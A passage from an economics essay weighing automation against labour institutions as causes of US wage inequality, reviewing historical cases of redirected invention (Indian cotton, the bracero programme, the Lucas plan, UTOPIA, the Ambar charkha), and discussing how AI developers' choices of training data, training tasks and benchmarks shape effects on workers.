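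Mishel and Bivens (2021), in *Identifying the policy levers generating wage suppression and wage inequality*, also exclude it. They work at the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that gets part of its funding from unions. In 2019 dollars, median hourly pay with benefits went from $20.48 in 1979 to $23.15 in 2017. If it had kept pace with productivity, it would have reached $33.10, which is 43 per cent more. (They describe this as a gap of 43 percentage points between two growth rates. On those dollar figures the growth rates are 62 and 13 per cent, which are 49 points apart.)

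Productivity growth can still help workers even when there is a large gap between productivity and pay. Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers found in *Productivity and Pay* (2018) that when productivity grew a percentage point faster, median pay tended to grow 0.7 to 1 point faster, even after 1973, so something else must have been holding pay down.

The American labour share fell mostly after 2000, whereas pay inequality grew fastest in the 1980s, so it is hard to explain both with one cause. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman's finding that labour's share has declined around the world since the early 1980s. They attributed about half of the decline to cheaper capital goods. American labour law can hardly have caused a worldwide fall, though several other countries weakened their unions in the same years.

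### The case for automation

The best-known estimate of technology's effect comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022). The paper attributes 50 to 70 per cent of the changes in the American wage structure over four decades to the relative decline in pay of groups that did routine work in rapidly automating industries.

They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race or ethnicity and place of birth, and estimated how much of each group's work machines had taken over. Leaving aside some smaller adjustments, the measure is

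exposure = sum over industries of (share of the group working in the industry × its concentration in routine jobs there × fall in the industry's labour share due to automation)

For example, suppose automation cut the labour share in one industry by 20 per cent and had no effect elsewhere. Two groups of workers each have half their members in that industry. Members of the first group who work there are 1.4 times as likely as the industry's average worker to do routine work, and those of the second are 0.4 times as likely. The first group's exposure is 0.5 × 1.4 × 20, or 14 per cent, and the second's is 0.5 × 0.4 × 20, or 4 per cent.

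An industry's labour share can fall for many reasons, so this measure of automation includes only the part of the fall predicted by the industry's adoption of robots, specialized software and dedicated machinery. These three explain about half of the differences between industries in how much the labour share fell. By this measure, groups in the middle and lower middle of the wage distribution lost 15 to 20 per cent of their tasks between 1980 and 2016, while people with postgraduate degrees lost very few.

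In a later version of the calculation, the wages of a group with ten points more exposure fell about 24 per cent relative to those of other groups, or about 20 per cent after controls for sex, education and how different industries fared. Exposure alone accounts for 66 per cent of the variation in wage changes between groups, and for 53 per cent with the controls.

But the comparison measures only how groups' pay changed relative to each other. If automation had raised or lowered everyone's pay equally, the effect would not appear in the result. The method also misses inequality within each group, and therefore much of the growth in pay at the top. Mishel and Bivens report that annual wages grew by 160 per cent for the top 1 per cent of earners between 1979 and 2019 and by 345 per cent for the top 0.1 per cent, against 26 per cent for the bottom 90 per cent. The loss of routine jobs does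 not obviously explain why a chief executive would earn several times as much as before.

The measure also assumes that only routine tasks were automated, and that within an industry every group lost them at the same rate. Routine work is often easy to offshore as well as automate, so the measure may count some offshoring as automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo tested for this and for the decline of unions, and concluded that neither changed their results much. The union test is hard to judge, because unions were strongest in many of the industries that automated most.

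### Automating jobs that pay rents

Acemoglu and Restrepo's newer work makes bargaining power part of the explanation for automation. As in the example of the unionized craftsman, employers save most by automating jobs that pay more than the workers could earn elsewhere. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) tested whether American employers had automated such jobs on a large scale.

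If they had, the worst-paid members of an exposed group should lose pay only because demand for the whole group falls, since they earn no rents. Members with better jobs should lose more, because some of them also lose their rents. The best-paid might escape these losses if their jobs can't be automated yet.

The data fit this quite well. For each ten points of exposure, wages fell by about 16 per cent in the lower part of a group's pay range and by 25 to 30 per cent between the 70th and 90th percentiles. At the 99th percentile, they fell about as much as in the lower part.

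A collapse of union pay could produce a similar pattern without any machines, since the better-paid members of a group with little education often had union jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo's second test helps answer this objection by holding the rent attached to each kind of job fixed and checking whether exposed workers had moved out of high-rent jobs. They measured a job's rent in two ways: how much less laid-off workers earned in their next job, and how seldom people quit, since few people leave a job that pays more than they could earn elsewhere. On both measures, exposed groups had moved into jobs with lower rents.

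Across all measures, the jobs lost to automation had paid about 35 per cent more than the workers' alternatives. The second test excludes changes in the pay of any given job, so an erosion of union wages alone could not have produced its result. Plant closures could have, and the controls for manufacturing may not account for all of them.

By one estimate, automation explains 52 per cent of the rise in inequality between groups since 1980. Lower demand for the exposed groups accounts for 42 percentage points of this, and the loss of rents, meaning pay above what workers could earn elsewhere, accounts for the other 10. Even on the strongest current case for technology as the cause, about a fifth of its effect depended on workers having already won higher pay.

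Cost savings from automation raised productivity by about 3 per cent over 36 years, but moving people into less productive jobs cancelled 60 to 90 per cent of that, leaving a net gain of between 0.3 and 1.3 per cent. Acemoglu, quoted in MIT SHASS's *Study*, a university news article, calls this one possible reason why so many patents have brought so little productivity growth. The figures depend heavily on an assumption that every kind of automation saved 30 per cent of costs, an estimate based on industrial robots. If office software saved much more, the net gain was larger.

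Acemoglu and Restrepo note that an employer with power over wages also has a reason to automate too much. Weaker unions therefore do not necessarily mean less wasteful automation. Suppose a firm is the main employer in a town and pays ten workers $20 an hour. To attract an eleventh, it must offer $21 and raise the other ten to $21 too. The eleventh worker therefore costs it $31 an hour, so the firm will buy a machine that does the job for $25 an hour, even though someone was willing to do it for $21.

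### The case for institutions

Levy and Temin trace the shared growth of the post-war years to a set of arrangements they name after the Treaty of Detroit, *Fortune* magazine's name for a five-year agreement between General Motors and the United Auto Workers in 1950. The agreement added to the terms General Motors had offered the union in May 1948, under which pay would rise with the cost of living, plus 2 per cent a year so that workers shared in productivity growth. Other carmakers, then steel and rubber firms, accepted similar terms, and many employers without unions roughly matched them.

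In return, the union left decisions about production and investment to the company. *Fortune* wrote that GM "may have paid a billion for peace but it got a bargain". At Kongsberg in Norway, by contrast, the union wanted a say in the machines themselves. The American arrangement is good evidence that workers can share in growth for a generation without any influence over machine design. But it also left workers with little control over the machines to fall back on when the pay formulas weakened.

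Government policy supported the bargain. In 1938 a full-time worker on the minimum wage of 25 cents an hour earned 27 per cent of average output per worker, and by 2005 the share was less than half that. The top rate of income tax reached 79 per cent in 1936 and stayed high after the war, so executives had less to gain from pressing for huge salaries. Levy and Temin cite an estimate by Carola Frydman and Raven Saks that executives in the 1950s and 1960s would have earned 35 per cent more under the tax rates of 2000.

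These supports gave way in the 1980s. President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers in 1981, and the federal minimum wage stayed at $3.35 from that year until 1990 while prices rose. Levy and Temin argue that technology did more damage once the institutions had gone. Their history makes this believable, but too much changed at once to determine from it how much more damage technology did.

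Mishel and Bivens estimate that excessive unemployment, weaker collective bargaining and a form of globalization that favoured corporations account for 55 per cent of the gap between productivity and median pay. They attribute another 20 per cent to practices such as subcontracting, contracts that stop people from joining a competitor, and narrower rights to overtime pay. They conclude that automation has done nothing to hold down the median wage for at least 25 years.

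That total of three-quarters depends on some debatable choices. They count globalization as a policy, which is reasonable for trade agreements but less so for cheaper shipping or China's own reforms. They also add up effects that overlap, since high unemployment helps weaken unions. Their rejection of automation as an explanation is strongest for the years after 1995, and this conflicts with Acemoglu and Restrepo less than it seems to. The newer paper found some signs that the loss of rents was greatest early in the period, as expected if employers automated the most overpaid jobs first.

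The best long-run evidence on unions comes from opinion polls. Official surveys did not record individual union membership before 1973, but Gallup had been asking about it since 1936. Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2021) assembled about 980,000 responses for *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century*. Union households had a steady income premium of roughly 10 to 22 per cent over the decades. At the height of union membership, these households were less educated and more often nonwhite than other households, so unions were raising the pay of people who would otherwise have earned less.

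Farber and colleagues tested whether unions caused the fall in inequality by studying two bursts of union growth that resulted from federal policy, one after unions were legalized in 1935 and the other when the wartime labour board pushed employers to accept them. They found that unions explain a significant share of the fall in inequality between the mid-1930s and the late 1940s. There was no comparable burst of invention that would explain the timing of the fall. But this does not prove that the later decline of unions raised inequality by as much as their growth had reduced it.

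In *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages* (2021), Nicole Fortin, Thomas Lemieux and Neil Lloyd studied that decline from 1979 to 2017, including effects on workers whom unions and minimum wages do not cover directly. Employers may pay more to discourage their staff from forming a union, and no longer need to when unions in their state and industry weaken. Including this effect doubled the estimated contribution of union decline to inequality among men. A minimum wage can similarly raise wages that are already slightly above it, because employers want to keep a pay gap between new recruits and experienced workers. With this included, the falling real value of the minimum wage explained two-thirds of the rise in inequality in the lower half of women's pay range.

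The minimum-wage result is the hardest to explain by technology, because Congress sets the minimum and inflation erodes it, and neither has much to do with what machines can do. The union result is more open to doubt. Unions may have declined fastest where employers were automating, in which case some of the "threat" effect would be due to automation.

Part of the disagreement arises because the studies explain different kinds of inequality. Unions mostly narrow pay differences among people with similar education, whereas Acemoglu and Restrepo's 52 per cent figure refers to differences between groups, so both findings can be right.

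### Robots in Germany and the United States

Rich countries can buy much the same machines, so differences in how their workers fared may show the effect of institutions. Industrial robots are the best-studied case. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared local areas in America whose industries were more or less exposed to robots. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* reports their finding that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. In a population of 100,000 adults, that is 200 fewer people with jobs.

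By 2014 Germany had around 7.6 robots for every thousand workers, compared with about 1.6 in the United States, yet manufacturing still employed a far larger share of the workforce in Germany. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen and colleagues found that robots reduced manufacturing employment in German regions, but that new jobs in business services made up for the losses. An earlier version of the study put the loss at about two manufacturing jobs per robot.

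Robots did not make existing factory workers more likely to lose their jobs. Many of these workers moved to different work for the same employer. The jobs that robots eliminated were ones firms would otherwise have offered to young people entering the labour market.

German law makes this outcome more likely. Employees in any workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council. Management must consult it about new technical equipment, get its agreement before installing equipment that can monitor people, and negotiate compensation if a major change will cost many jobs. Unions usually bargain over pay for a whole industry, so the councils can concentrate on what happens inside the firm.

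Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory gives one reason this could matter. Their argument that rents lead to wasteful automation assumes that workers bargain over pay and the employer then decides alone how many people to keep. If they bargain over jobs as well, they can agree to keep anyone whose work is worth more at the firm than elsewhere, and divide the gain. A works council that trades flexibility for job security comes closer to such joint bargaining than a contract like the Treaty of Detroit, which settled pay and left the rest to management.

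Existing workers can be protected without labour gaining a larger share of income. In the German regions most exposed to robots, output per worker rose and the labour share fell. People outside the protected jobs bore some of the losses, as the older piecers did in Lancashire's spinning rooms.

Another weakness of the comparison is that Germany and America differ in much more than labour law. German firms make robots as well as use them, and they sold cars and machinery to fast-growing markets abroad. The German workforce was ageing, so firms could shrink by not replacing people who retired. Any of these could have saved jobs even without works councils.

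### Why the shares can exceed 100 per cent

Automation explains 52 per cent of the rise in inequality between groups, and policy explains 75 per cent of the gap between productivity and median pay. These shares cannot be added because they measure different outcomes. Even in studies of the same outcome, the shares attributed to the two causes can total more than 100 per cent.

Suppose a machinist earns $30 an hour. If the plant automates while his union is strong, the union secures retraining and his pay falls only to $28. If the union collapses but no new machine arrives, his pay also falls to $28. In fact both happen, and his pay falls to $20. One economist compares this with the $28 he would have earned without the machine, and attributes $8 of the $10 loss, or 80 per cent, to automation. Another compares it with the $28 he would have earned with a strong union, and attributes 80 per cent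 to the union's collapse. Both calculations are correct, and both include the $6 he lost only because the two changes happened together.

Measuring the effect of each change on its own gives very different numbers. The machine alone would have cost him $2, and so would the loss of the union, so each accounts for 20 per cent, leaving 60 per cent that neither accounts for alone. The first calculation is more useful for choosing a remedy, because in this example either a different machine or a stronger union would have prevented most of the harm.

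The shares attributed to automation and weaker unions can also add up to more than 100 per cent if other causes narrowed the gap. Suppose automation widened a gap by 80 units and weaker unions widened it by 60, while more schooling narrowed it by 40. The gap grew by 100, and the first two causes account for 140 per cent of that growth. In practice, the two causes affect each other. Higher union pay can lead firms to automate sooner, and automation can eliminate jobs in the plants where unions were strong.

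Separating them requires places that differ in both respects, for reasons that have nothing to do with each other. A researcher could then estimate

change in pay = a + b·R + c·P + d·(R × P)

where R is exposure to robots and P is the strength of workers' protection. The number d measures how much protection changes the effect of a robot, which is what the separate studies of technology and institutions leave out. Exposure could come from advances in robotics abroad, and protection from a legal cut-off that nobody chose with robots in mind. The researcher would also have to check whether protection changed how many robots firms bought, and follow the people who left or were never hired. Boustan and colleagues' finding that new machine tools reduced non-union employment but not clearly union employment is a comparison of this kind, except that unionized plants differed from the others in many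 ways.

German law required certain corporations founded before August 1994 to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, but exempted similar ones founded just afterwards. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, compares the two groups. Firms with worker directors had more capital per worker and outsourced less, but they did not pay higher wages. So a modest formal say for workers did not deter investment in machinery or win them a larger share of the proceeds. However, a minority of board seats is a weak form of power, and most of these employees could already rely on industry-wide agreements or a works council, while most American workers have neither.

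## Has the direction of invention been changed before?

Wars, migration laws and fuel taxes have all changed what inventors worked on, usually without anyone planning it. Economists have estimated how much invention shifted in several of these cases. Engineers and unions have also tried to design machines to benefit workers, with much less success.

### What inventors respond to

The theory of directed technical change starts from the fact that people who design machines hope to sell them. A design is worth more if many producers can use it and if their product sells for a good price. In a model by Acemoglu, which Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, applies to cotton, the value of a new machine design is

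V = β · p^(1/α) · Z / r

Z is the amount of the input the machine works with, such as Indian cotton; p is the price of the goods made from it; α is the input's share of production costs; r is the interest rate; and β is a constant. A larger supply of the input expands the market for the machine but makes the goods cheaper, so the two effects work against each other.

Suppose α is 0.5 and the supply of the input doubles. If the price of the goods falls by 20 per cent, the design becomes 28 per cent more valuable (2 × 0.8² = 1.28). If the price falls by 40 per cent, the design loses 28 per cent of its value. The price falls less when producers can easily swap one input for another. In the model, inventors favour the more plentiful input if the elasticity of substitution is above 1. If the elasticity is above 2, they favour that input so strongly that its relative price ends up higher than before.

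This is more complicated for workers, because a machine can either replace them or help them do their work. When labour is scarce, replacing workers saves more money, but a machine that helps workers has fewer potential users. San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, sets out both cases and concludes that we cannot tell from theory alone whether a labour shortage speeds up or slows invention.

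Because of path dependence, in which past work makes similar work cheaper, a temporary push could also have lasting effects.

### Machines for Indian cotton

In 1860 Britain bought 77 per cent of its raw cotton from the United States and 17 per cent from India. The American Civil War began the next year, and the Union navy blockaded the southern ports. British cotton output fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or worked short time.

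Mills turned to Indian cotton, which was harder to prepare. Its small seeds clung to the fibre, and American gins, the machines used to remove seeds, tended to cut up the fibres. The cotton was also dirty, partly because middlemen added dirt or salt water to increase its weight.

Hanlon collected British patents from 1855 to 1876 for 22 kinds of machine used in preparing and spinning fibre. Three of these kinds dealt with these problems by removing seeds (gins), loosening the packed fibres or taking out dirt. Their share of the patents was 4 to 6 per cent before the war and rose above 15 per cent during it. The machine maker Dobson & Barlow, which had sold no gins just before the war, went through four gin designs in four years. Hanlon estimates that mills wasted 22 per cent of their Indian cotton in 1862 and 15.5 to 18 per cent by 1866–68.

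The price changes were more surprising. Indian cotton had become much more plentiful relative to American cotton, so its relative price should have fallen. It did at first, but it recovered from late 1862 and stayed at or above the pre-war level until 1874. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful, but the supplies were small, so inventors largely ignored them, and their relative prices stayed low.

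This is good evidence that inventions can raise the value of the input they are designed to use, as advocates of pro-worker technology want them to do for labour. But mills had few alternatives to Indian cotton, whereas employers who find workers expensive can try to do without them. The higher price also may not have reached the growers, since several middlemen handled the cotton on its way to port.

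### American farms after 1964

From 1942 the bracero agreements let Mexican labourers work on American farms for a season at a time. In later years almost half a million came annually. President Kennedy said the programme harmed the wages and employment of American farm workers, and the government ended it on the last day of 1964.

Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, used archival records to work out how heavily each state had relied on braceros, then compared farm wages before and after. Their model predicts that, if farmers had not changed how they worked, wages would have risen about 12 per cent in a state where braceros had been 30 per cent of seasonal workers. Instead, real wages grew at similar rates in states that lost many braceros and states that lost few, and faster in states that had never had any. American workers did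 not get noticeably more farm jobs.

Tomato growers in California replaced the braceros with machines. The mechanical harvester that Winner wrote about had been available since the late 1950s and roughly doubled how much each worker could harvest, but few growers used it until the braceros left. Californian growers then adopted it very quickly. Growers in Ohio, where almost no braceros had worked, made no such switch. A sudden shortage of cheap labour explains this timing better than Winner's account. For crops that no machine could harvest, such as lettuce and asparagus, farmers in the affected states mostly grew less.

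Those tomato growers were adopting an existing machine. San compared 16 crops to test whether inventors also responded. Foreign workers had done 55 per cent of the seasonal work on lettuce in 1964 but only 2 per cent on tobacco. He searched the text of harvesting and mowing patents from 1948 to 1985 for the crops' names and found 2,563 patents that mentioned at least one.

After the programme ended, inventors produced about 3.3 per cent more patents a year for each additional percentage point of a crop's labour that had been foreign. A crop with one standard deviation more exposure, or about 16 points, had 71 per cent more patents. The average crop had only about four such patents a year, so this meant roughly three more. The effect was stronger for tasks that needed a lot of labour, which suggests that inventors were mainly trying to save labour.

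Congress and two presidents had wanted to help farm workers but ended up encouraging inventors to replace them. Farm owners lost as well. In the states that had used braceros, farm values in the counties that depended most on them fell relative to those in other counties, so the new machines did not make up for the lost labour.

### When labour becomes cheaper

Germany provides a test in the opposite direction. About 2.5 million ethnic Germans moved there from eastern Europe between 1990 and 2006, and most took low-skilled jobs. At first they could settle where they liked, but from 1996 most West German states assigned them to districts by quota, and anyone who moved away within three years lost welfare benefits. The quotas depended mainly on population and area, so they had little to do with what local firms were inventing.

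Danzer, Feuerbaum and Gaessler (2024), in *Labor supply and automation innovation*, compared 127 regions that received different numbers of these migrants. They trained a machine-learning model to recognize automation patents from their wording. Where the migrants increased the low-skilled workforce by 10 per cent, automation's share of patents fell by about 3.3 percentage points, from an average of 26.9 per cent. That is about two and a half fewer automation patents a year in a typical region. The number of other patents hardly changed.

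The effect came mostly from large manufacturers, which seem to have been inventing for their own factories. It appeared only in regions where workers had been hard to find. Wages did not fall measurably, perhaps because German unions and labour law kept them steady, so firms apparently had less reason to automate simply because they could fill their vacancies.

Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *Induced Automation Innovation*, looked at wages directly. Machine makers sell to many countries, so the wages their customers pay depend on where those customers are. They used each firm's earlier patents to estimate how much of its market was in each of 41 countries. For example, if a firm has a fifth of its market in a country where low-skill wages rise by 5 per cent, the low-skill wages its customers pay rise by about 1 per cent on average.

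In a sample of 3,236 firms, a 1 per cent rise in low-skilled workers' wages led to between 2 and 5 per cent more automation patents. Higher wages for skilled workers had roughly the opposite effect, probably because automated machinery needs skilled people to run it. Neither had a clear effect on the same firms' other machinery patents. These estimates come from small wage differences, typically about 3 per cent after allowing for lasting differences between firms and for trends in their industries, so they are a poor guide to the effect of a very large wage rise.

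Germany's Hartz reforms of 2003 to 2005 lowered the cost of low-skilled labour, partly by cutting benefits for the long-term unemployed. Hémous and colleagues compared non-German firms by their exposure to the German market. Between 2005 and 2010, a firm with a tenth of its market exposure in Germany increased its automation patenting by about 27 per cent less than a firm with none.

Employers' labour costs therefore influence how much effort goes into automation, but this finding is awkward for anyone who wants to help workers. Higher minimum wages also led to more automation patents. When labour became cheaper and automation slowed in the two German cases, there was no visible rise in other patents, including those for machines that make workers more valuable.

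University of Zurich researchers want to know whether rising pay for skilled workers has encouraged the development of AI, according to *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology*. Their patent data cover machinery and end in 2011, so they cannot answer that question.

### Fuel prices and cleaner cars

People who believe that governments can redirect technology usually point to clean energy. The best-known study is *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), by Philippe Aghion, Antoine Dechezleprêtre, David Hémous and two colleagues. It sorted car-industry patents into clean ones, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, and dirty ones, for combustion engines. Like the later study of wages, it used the location of a firm's past patents to estimate which countries' fuel prices mattered to that firm.

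Firms facing higher fuel prices, including tax, produced more clean patents and fewer dirty ones. According to Hémous and colleagues, a 1 per cent change in price changed patenting by 0.5 to 3 per cent, a slightly weaker response than they found for wages. Firms with more clean patents in the past, or with inventors in places where others had worked on clean cars, also later produced more clean patents, and the same pattern held for dirty ones. In a simulation with fuel prices 40 per cent above their 2005 level, clean knowledge overtook dirty knowledge after about fifteen years.

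Solar power depended more on guaranteed sales. A German law of 2000 entitled owners of solar panels to sell their electricity at a fixed price for twenty years, and electricity customers covered the cost through their bills. Manufacturers, increasingly in China, could count on demand, so they expanded. The price of panels fell by roughly 90 per cent in the decade after 2009. Researchers had been improving solar cells since the 1950s, decades before the law.

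Clean energy meets most of the conditions for a successful change of design. A workable alternative existed, though it was expensive at first, and public money and taxes supported it until engineers made it cheaper. This is stronger evidence that governments can redirect invention than any of the labour studies, because nobody in those cases was trying to redirect it.

### Why carbon is easier

Burning a litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, no matter who burns it or why. A government can therefore tax the fuel without judging any invention, and drivers and carmakers will work out which engines save money. There is no comparable measure of a machine's effect on workers. The self-acting mule had different effects in Lancashire and New England, so an inspector examining the machine could not have predicted who would gain.

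Economists can measure automation roughly. Hémous and colleagues searched European patents for terms such as "robot" and "numerical control", found the technical categories where those terms were most common, and counted every patent in those categories as automation. The method works well for averages over thousands of patents, because mistakes tend to cancel out, but they accept that it may misclassify individual patents. That would be a serious fault if a tax or subsidy were based on it, especially once inventors learned which words to avoid. Even a perfect measure of automation would not show whether displaced workers found better jobs.

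The price incentive also works differently for labor. A carbon tax raises the cost of something governments want less of, so inventors look for ways to avoid it. Higher wages likewise give inventors a reason to avoid workers. To get the same help from prices, a government would have to use taxes and subsidies to make workers cheaper to employ without reducing their take-home pay.

Guaranteed sales may transfer to AI better than prices do. When the US Air Force created a market for numerically controlled machine tools, it could specify what it wanted to buy, so it did not need a general measure of a good machine tool. A hospital or school system could in principle specify AI tools that its staff can understand and correct. It would still have to know what helps workers, but only in jobs it already knows well.

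### The Lucas plan

Lucas Aerospace made aircraft components in Britain, about half of them for military use. It employed about 13,000 people in the mid-1970s, after years of job cuts. Shop stewards, the workplace representatives of its unions, expected more cuts and decided to propose other products the company could make. They asked union members at each site what they could produce with their skills and machines. In January 1976 they presented a plan with about 150 products, including heat pumps, kidney machines, hybrid engines for vehicles and a bus that could run on both roads and railways.

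Some of the plan's ideas covered how people would work as well as what they would make. Mike Cooley, an engineer who helped lead the plan, disliked robots that copied a skill and made the skilled person unnecessary. The plan proposed remote-controlled devices for dangerous places such as the seabed. They would follow an operator's hands and still depend on the operator's judgement.

The stewards and their members did most of this work in their own time. Polytechnics and universities helped with a few prototypes, including a working road-rail bus. Management said the company should stick to aerospace and refused to negotiate over the plan, and the Labour government would not force it to negotiate. Lucas dismissed Cooley in 1981. The Greater London Council then hired him and paid for workshops where engineers and residents could develop products, but Parliament abolished the council in 1986.

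Lucas never tried the plan because the stewards had no right to decide what the company made. No other firm took on the whole plan either, so we don't know whether it would have succeeded. The stewards chose some products well, since heat pumps and hybrid vehicles later became large industries. But most of the proposed products had no established market in 1976, and a company could reasonably have doubted that they would be profitable. The plan is therefore better evidence that workers can think of useful products than that those products would have protected their jobs.

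### UTOPIA

The UTOPIA project, which ran from 1981 to about 1985, had the narrower aim of designing a computer system for newspaper production. Newspapers were replacing metal type with computers, and printing workers feared that their skill in arranging pages would disappear. Earlier Scandinavian projects, like the one that led to Norway's data agreements, had helped unions bargain over systems that employers were already considering. The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union and a group of Swedish and Danish researchers thought bargaining at that stage was too late, because all the systems on offer were designed around similar assumptions about who would do the work. They set out to design a different one with public research money.

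Printing workers could not judge a technical specification, so the researchers built mock-ups. They used a labeled cardboard box as a laser printer and pictures on a wall or screen as a display. Workers laid out imaginary pages and explained what was wrong. They wanted, for example, to see the whole page while working on a detail. Liber, a state-owned Swedish publisher, used some of the results in a commercial system it was developing for newspapers, and the Stockholm paper *Aftonbladet* tried part of that system.

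The system never became a commercial success. The Macintosh and PageMaker, a page-layout program released in 1985, soon let people without a printer's training lay out pages on a desktop computer. A tool designed for skilled printers could not preserve their jobs on its own, because its design gave newspapers no reason to keep employing them.

But the method of designing together with future users, using mock-ups, spread around the world as "participatory design". It may have spread so much more widely than the union's original purpose because software companies could adopt it without giving workers any say over jobs.

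### The Ambar charkha

In India, Mahatma Gandhi had made hand spinning part of the movement against British rule, partly because it gave poor villagers work in the months when farms needed few workers. The traditional wheel, or charkha, was too slow to earn them much. In 1929 his spinners' association offered 100,000 rupees for a better wheel that would suit a village home and cost no more than 150 rupees, but nobody won the prize.

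After independence, Ekambaranathan, an inventor from south India, built the Ambar charkha, a spinning wheel with four hand-turned spindles and rollers that drew out the fibres as in a water-frame. It produced several times as much yarn as the old wheel. The government included it in the five-year plan that began in 1956 and helped pay for wheels and training. A tax on mill-made cloth supported hand-made cloth.

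The wheel worked as its inventor intended, but it could not compete with mills on cost. Critics, including the young economist Amartya Sen, doubted that it could pay for itself. Spinners earned little, and many wheels stood idle. Later versions are still in use, mostly for cloth that sells because it is subsidized or because buyers value it as handmade.

This wheel was close to the cottage water-frame that Arkwright's partnership had refused to license. It was not a fair test of what such a machine could have done in 1770, because by the 1950s engineers had spent well over a century improving factory spinning. But it shows that a government can keep a worker-friendly design in use for decades if it keeps subsidizing it. Unlike solar panels, the wheel never became cheap enough to do without subsidies.

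### How long the changes lasted

Patents responded quickly in every measured case. Indian-cotton patents peaked in 1863, two years after the war began. The strongest effect in the wage study also came after two years. Harvesting patents peaked three to four years after the braceros left, and the German migrants had their largest effect in the fourth year. The fastest responses probably included inventions that were nearly finished when conditions changed.

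The change in invention seems to have lasted longer where the incentive did. By 1867, two years after the Civil War, the share of patents for Indian-cotton machines had fallen back to 6 per cent. The German effect faded from the fifth year, as fewer migrants arrived. The bracero programme never returned, and harvesting patents stayed high for at least 15 to 20 years. Path dependence was therefore too weak to keep invention on its new course in Lancashire, but it can strengthen the effect of a lasting incentive. When Hémous and colleagues simulated a permanent 10 per cent fall in the pay advantage of skilled workers, automation's share of machinery patents rose by 4.3 percentage points. Slightly more than half of that rise came from inventors building on each other's work.

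Getting new machines into use can take much longer than changing what inventors patent. Californian growers switched to the tomato harvester within a few years because it already existed, but solar power needed decades of research and subsidy. A government that wanted machines to favour workers could probably change what inventors patent within one term of office, but it might have to keep paying for several more terms before workers noticed any difference.

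## What AI developers can and cannot choose

Richard Roberts built the self-acting mule, which could only spin yarn. The companies that train large AI models mostly don't know what their customers will use them for. The same model can draft contracts, answer a shop's customers or write software, and in each case it can assist a worker or replace one. Several groups therefore share the choice of how AI affects work. Developers decide what a model learns, outside researchers write many of the tests it has to pass, product designers decide how people use it, and employers decide how many workers to keep.

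### Training data

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a very large collection of text. The developer chooses that text, and could in principle leave out whatever would let the model replace a particular kind of worker.

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose training left out material about cyberattacks to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot found this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. This doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the omission cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since then.

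The likely reason is that breaking into a computer takes ordinary programming knowledge, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The skills needed to help a worker and to replace one overlap even more. A developer can't teach a model to find the mistake in a set of accounts without also teaching it most of what it needs to prepare them. A developer could make its model bad at all accounting, but accountants would then lose a useful assistant, and their employers could buy a rival model.

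It is also hard for developers to keep material out of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, as Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), so anyone with enough computing power can now try to train the missing material back in.

### The tasks a model practises

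Developers next give the model tasks to attempt and adjust it so that successful attempts become more likely, a method called reinforcement learning. They write some of the tasks themselves and buy others from firms including Mechanize, which wants to automate the whole economy.

AI developers have a financial incentive to train models on tasks that a model can finish alone. A computer can check whether a program runs, so it can grade millions of attempts at writing one. But to reward a model for making an accountant better at her job, the developer needs an accountant, or a convincing simulation of one, to take part in the training.

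Even so, this stage offers a more useful choice than the training data does. Developers could reward a model for asking about an unclear instruction or admitting that it is unsure. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026), a paper for a leading machine-learning conference, that current tests mostly reward confident, definitive answers instead. They cite an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which the model that was most accurate on its own was not always the best partner, because people struggled to predict when it would be wrong. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 forms right and all its mistakes are on handwritten ones. Its user learns to check those and ends up with 100 correct forms. A second model gets 93 right, but its mistakes could be on any form, so a user who can't check everything may catch none of them.

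But a model that helps workers more can also be easier to use without them. If it can flag the forms it is likely to get wrong, an employer can keep one clerk to check those and let the model process the rest unattended.

### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks used to compare models. Developers write some, but academics, data companies and research groups write many others, and their choices affect what developers work on. GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, tests models on tasks from 44 occupations. Mercor, a company that sells expert-written data, has extended it with new tasks. Among the top five models on Mercor's list, Fable 5 has the lowest score on the original, 78.6 per cent, and the highest on the extension, 65.3 per cent. Grok 4.6 leads the original with 86 per cent but scores 61.8 per cent on the extension. Some developers may have prepared their models for the public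 tasks, but the new tasks may also require different skills.

Benchmark writers also choose which work to cover. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) criticizes other benchmarks for choosing fields by their share of the economy. The researchers' own benchmark covers fields where they expect the most advanced models to be worth the most, such as chip design, law and finance, and leaves out government and real estate. That makes sense for tracking the best models, but it directs attention to expensive professional work, where replacing people saves the most money.

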